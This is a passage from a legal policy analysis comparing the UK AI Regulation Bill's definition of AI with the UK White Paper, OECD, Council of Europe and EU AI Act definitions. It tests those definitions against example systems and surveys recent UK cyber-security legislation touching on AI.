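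Whether clause 7 covers the image generator therefore depends on how "deep or large language models" is read. Most people would take both adjectives to describe "language models", which excludes a diffusion model. The phrase could also mean "deep models, or large language models", which includes one. The second reading is less natural English but the better legal reading. Large language models are already deep, so "deep" adds very little on the first reading, and "other content" would be a strange phrase if it left out most image generators. The second reading does require "and" to be read loosely, as it is for the text chatbot, because a diffusion model produces pictures and no text.

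Some peers assumed that the Bill covered image generators. Lord Freyberg, for example, discussed Midjourney at length and welcomed the requirement for informed consent to the use of training data. That assumption wouldn't bind a court. When a bill's text is ambiguous, British courts can consult what its promoter told Parliament, provided the statement is clear. Holmes, the Bill's promoter, said only that "much would and should be included", which doesn't settle any of these five cases.

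The choice of reading matters a lot to photographers and illustrators. Under the narrower one, the developer of a diffusion model would have no duty under clause 5 to disclose which pictures it had trained on, and the Bill would lose one of its best uses. A developer whose language model generated the pictures itself would still have that duty. The government's 2025 draft for the national security rules avoids the problem by listing "digital content" among the outputs.

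### No threshold and no power to amend

Clause 7 has no threshold for capability or computing power. A credit formula with five weights and the most powerful model in the world both count as AI, and the regulations under clause 4 would have to require an officer for both. Some respondents to the consultation on the national security rules asked for thresholds based on computing power, but the changes the government announced in March 2026 did not include any.

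A threshold of this kind would have excluded the loan rules and the credit score and spared small firms a lot of doubt. It would probably also have excluded the CV-ranking tool, leaving Holmes's rejected applicant without the Bill's protection. The lack of a threshold fits his aims, because using a small model can lead to as unfair a rejection as using a large one. That choice would be easier to defend if the duties varied with the risk, but the requirement to have an AI officer is the same whatever the risk.

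Ministers could rewrite the main contents of clauses 1 to 4 by regulations, but clause 7 gives them no such power, so changing the definition would need another Act of Parliament. A minister could not, for example, use regulations to take thermostats out of the definition, or to put image generators back in if a court had excluded them.

Because ministers could not have changed the definition by regulations, it was protected from a minister who wanted to shrink the whole scheme by redefining AI. But it is odd that ministers could have rewritten a principle such as fairness, which is unlikely to go out of date, and not the definition, which depends on a technology that changes every few months. The same wording appears in the 2021 Regulations, which are secondary legislation, so ministers can replace it there with new regulations. If the Bill had passed, they would have needed a new Act to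 replace it in clause 7.

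## How UK government, international and EU definitions differ

When Lord Holmes introduced his Bill, the UK government was deliberately avoiding a legal definition of AI, while the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU were settling on nearly identical definitions. Clause 7 of the Bill differs from both approaches because it uses words that the government wrote in 2021 for screening company takeovers.

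### Two characteristics in place of a legal definition

Holmes told peers at second reading that he had been "very cognisant" of the government's White Paper, according to Hansard. He put its five principles in clause 2 but did not use its description of AI.

The White Paper identifies AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Through training, an adaptive system finds patterns in data, often ones that people can't easily see, and may learn to do things its programmers never planned. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. The government chose these characteristics because adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system produced a result, and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible.

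This description would exclude a basic thermostat and a lender's hand-written rules, since nobody trains them. It covers image generators, which the White Paper uses as one of its worked examples.

The government did not adopt a legal definition because no general definition had wide support and it expected a rigid one to go out of date. It also planned no blanket rules for particular technologies, so it didn't need a definition that a court could enforce. In an earlier policy paper, from July 2022, the government had expected regulators to write more detailed definitions for their own sectors.

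The argument about blanket rules holds only for a government that isn't creating new duties. A company that has to appoint an AI officer needs to know whether its software counts as AI, and it can't tell from two loosely described characteristics. Holmes therefore needed a firmer definition, but he could have based it on the White Paper's. Requiring the software to learn from data would have clearly excluded thermostats and pocket calculators.

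### The claim of alignment with the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries including the UK, first defined an "AI system" in 2019 as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. On 8 November 2023 it adopted a new version, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The new version adds that systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

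The announcement of the Bill on the website of Chris Holmes called its definition "broadly aligned" with the OECD's, without specifying a version.

That is a fair description if the comparison is with the OECD's 2019 definition. Both definitions list the same three outputs and require an objective. The OECD also published a longer account in 2019, in which a system perceives environments, turns those perceptions into a model and uses the model to suggest options. This is close to the three tasks in clause 7. However, the OECD defines a system, whereas the Bill defines a "technology enabling" the making of one. The OECD's wording also has no equivalent of the Bill's phrase about cognitive abilities, on which most of the hard cases depend.

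The claim is weaker against the 2023 version of the OECD definition. The Bill requires a "specific objective", whereas the OECD added implicit objectives because developers don't always write down what a system should aim for. Its March 2024 memorandum gives the example of large language models, which learn their objectives by imitating human text and from people's ratings of their answers. An implicit objective can still be specific. A video site's recommendation software may in effect maximise viewing time even if nobody set that objective, and clause 7 could cover that. But clause 7 fits general-purpose systems poorly, because they have no single objective that anyone could name.

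The difference over "content" matters more. The OECD acknowledges in its memorandum that writing text could be seen as a series of decisions or predictions about words, but it gave content its own category because generating it had become so important. The OECD puts "such as" before its list of outputs, so an output that isn't listed can still count. The Bill's list is closed and omits "content". Clause 7(2) adds generative AI, but it is still unclear whether the Bill covers image generators.

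Holmes already had a full draft of the Bill when the OECD changed its definition, the day before the Lords ballot, which helps explain why he did not use the new version. But he still had not adopted it when he reintroduced the Bill in March 2025, sixteen months after the change. That is hard to reconcile with his own aims, because he named interoperability as one of the principles running through the Bill, and the AI Authority was supposed to promote compatibility with other countries' rules.

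### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UK signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Article 2 of the treaty repeats the OECD's 2023 definition of AI almost word for word.

The treaty's explanatory report contrasts AI systems with simpler, traditional software that automatically carries out rules written only by people. It also allows countries to define AI more precisely in their own law, as long as they don't narrow the treaty's scope. Clause 7 would be a risky way to do this because a court could read it as excluding diffusion image generators, which would make UK law narrower than the treaty on one of the best-known kinds of AI.

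Signing the treaty did not change UK law. Parties must apply it to public authorities and companies acting for them, and must address the risks from other private companies in a suitable way. Holmes's Bill instead places its main duties on businesses.

### The EU AI Act, element by element

When Holmes's Bill appeared, Data Protection Report's *Artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2023) pointed out that the EU had struggled to agree on a definition that was neither too wide nor too narrow. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, relied on a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods. The final Act, which became law in 2024, dropped the list and followed the OECD's definition.

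Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This excludes very little, because any system that can produce an output without a person controlling every step has some autonomy. The system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes this optional, so a model that stops learning before its release still counts. The White Paper's adaptivity differs because it includes training that finished long ago.

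The most important element of the EU AI Act's definition is inference, meaning that the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) describe this as going beyond basic data processing through learning, reasoning or modelling. They exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Machine learning clearly meets the inference requirement, as do some older systems that nobody trains, such as medical expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge.

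The objectives and outputs are the same as the OECD's, including "content" as an output. The outputs must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, but almost any useful output can do this.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which simple software falls outside the EU definition of AI. They exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation; basic data processing, such as sorting a database; classical heuristics, such as a chess program that scores positions by a formula its programmers wrote; and simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's sales from the past average. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission declined to give a complete list of what the definition includes or excludes.

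The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. The model's developer must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer has further duties on testing and security.

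The European Commission proposed changes to the EU AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify the duties it imposes, but did not propose changing the definition in Article 3(1).

| | The Bill | White Paper | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 and Council of Europe | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit defined | Technology enabling the programming or training of a device or software | AI systems, including products and services | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system; general-purpose AI models separately |
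| Test for intelligence | Processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities" | Adaptivity and autonomy | No separate test | Inferring how to generate outputs | Inferring how to generate outputs, with some autonomy |
| Objectives | Specific | Not mentioned | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Recommendations, predictions or decisions | No list | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Open list that includes content | Open list that includes content |
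| Generative AI | Named, as "deep or large language models" | Appears in examples | Not mentioned | Covered by "content" | Covered by "content"; many of the models are also general-purpose |
| Thresholds | None | None | None | None | None for AI systems; 10²⁵ calculations for presumed systemic risk in models |

### The five systems under EU law

A basic thermostat is not an AI system under the EU definition, because people wrote its only rule and it infers nothing. The best reading of the Bill also excludes it, though the reasoning is less certain. A thermostat that learns a family's habits is AI under both definitions.

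Clause 7 of the bill probably covers the hand-written loan rules, but the EU Act excludes them because people alone wrote them. The exclusion makes it much clearer to companies whether the Act applies to them, but a lender could avoid the Act by replacing a trained model with a short list of rules that rejects mostly the same applicants.

A credit score based on regression is the hardest case in EU law. A computer derives the weights from past borrowers' records, which looks like inference, and the AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Yet the Commission's guidelines name logistic regression, the method behind many credit scores, among the established techniques that fall outside the definition of an AI system. But that passage is about optimisation, and it would be strange for the Act to list credit scoring and exclude its most familiar form. The score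 is therefore probably an AI system under the Act, as it is under the Bill, but a lender who disagreed could cite the guidelines.

The Bill's and the EU's definitions both cover a chatbot built on a large language model. Only the EU's clearly covers a diffusion image generator, which infers from a written description how to produce content. The generator's underlying model may also count as general-purpose under EU law. Commission guidelines published in July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it can turn text into images and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A photographer would then be entitled to see a public summary of what the developer trained it on. The fuller record under clause 5 of the Bill would go to the AI Authority instead.

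### Sorting by risk after defining AI

The EU can use a broad definition because meeting it usually has few consequences. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending and education, and requires openness about chatbots and deepfakes. In its guidelines, the Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. As passed, the Act placed one duty on companies using any AI system, which was to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have softened this duty.

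The Bill does not sort AI systems into categories with different duties. In a doubtful case, the reading of the definition of AI in clause 7 therefore determines whether a company has all of the duties on users of AI or none.

EU law would put most of the burden for the furniture maker's CV-ranking tool on the vendor, which would have to manage the quality of its training data, test the tool and document how it works. The furniture maker would have to follow the vendor's instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it was using a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. The Bill has no such duty towards applicants. Under EU law, the firm's spam filter would not need an AI officer or an audit.

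Vendors can still dispute scope when a law sorts AI by risk. Under the EU AI Act, they can argue that a tool on the high-risk list poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the tool profiles people, as one that ranks applicants does. But these disputes are about what the software does to people, which is more useful to argue about than whether comparing two numbers approximates thought.

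### Recent UK wording

Parliament has since legislated on automated decisions without making the rules depend on a definition of AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the data protection rules on automated decision-making, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes. The revised rules depend on whether a decision significantly affects someone and whether a person was meaningfully involved in making it. The lender's hand-written rules, which the EU AI Act leaves out, are covered if they refuse applicants automatically. The applicant can then contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

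The Joint Committee on Human Rights's September 2026 report opens with a chapter on the definition of AI, the life cycle of an AI system and foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many purposes). The committee's reasons for concern resemble the White Paper's: it is often unclear why an AI system produced a result. The committee wants a risk-based law, which would be closer to the EU's and could work with a broad definition better than Holmes's Bill can.

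The government's most recent step is narrower. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October 2026, the AI minister warned that advanced AI agents could behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026). The minister promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. A week later, the government tabled an AI amendment to that bill to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

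In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and sanction those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the law could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. Scope would then depend largely on who relies on the AI, so the law might cover a model that helped to run a power grid but would not cover the furniture maker's CV tool.

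Smith objected that the government had introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny. Smith also feared that the powers would slow Britain's access to foreign models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

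Members of both Houses had already tried to add AI to the cyber bill with their own wording. In February 2026 the Conservative frontbencher Ben Spencer moved an amendment on incident reports that referred to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This wording uses the White Paper's two characteristics but requires only one of them, and limiting it to machine learning excludes thermostats and systems that follow hand-written rules.

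In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a "relevant digital service" in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In their explanatory note, they said they wanted to find out whether the definition covered generative AI models, including language models and AI agents.

The cyber bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).
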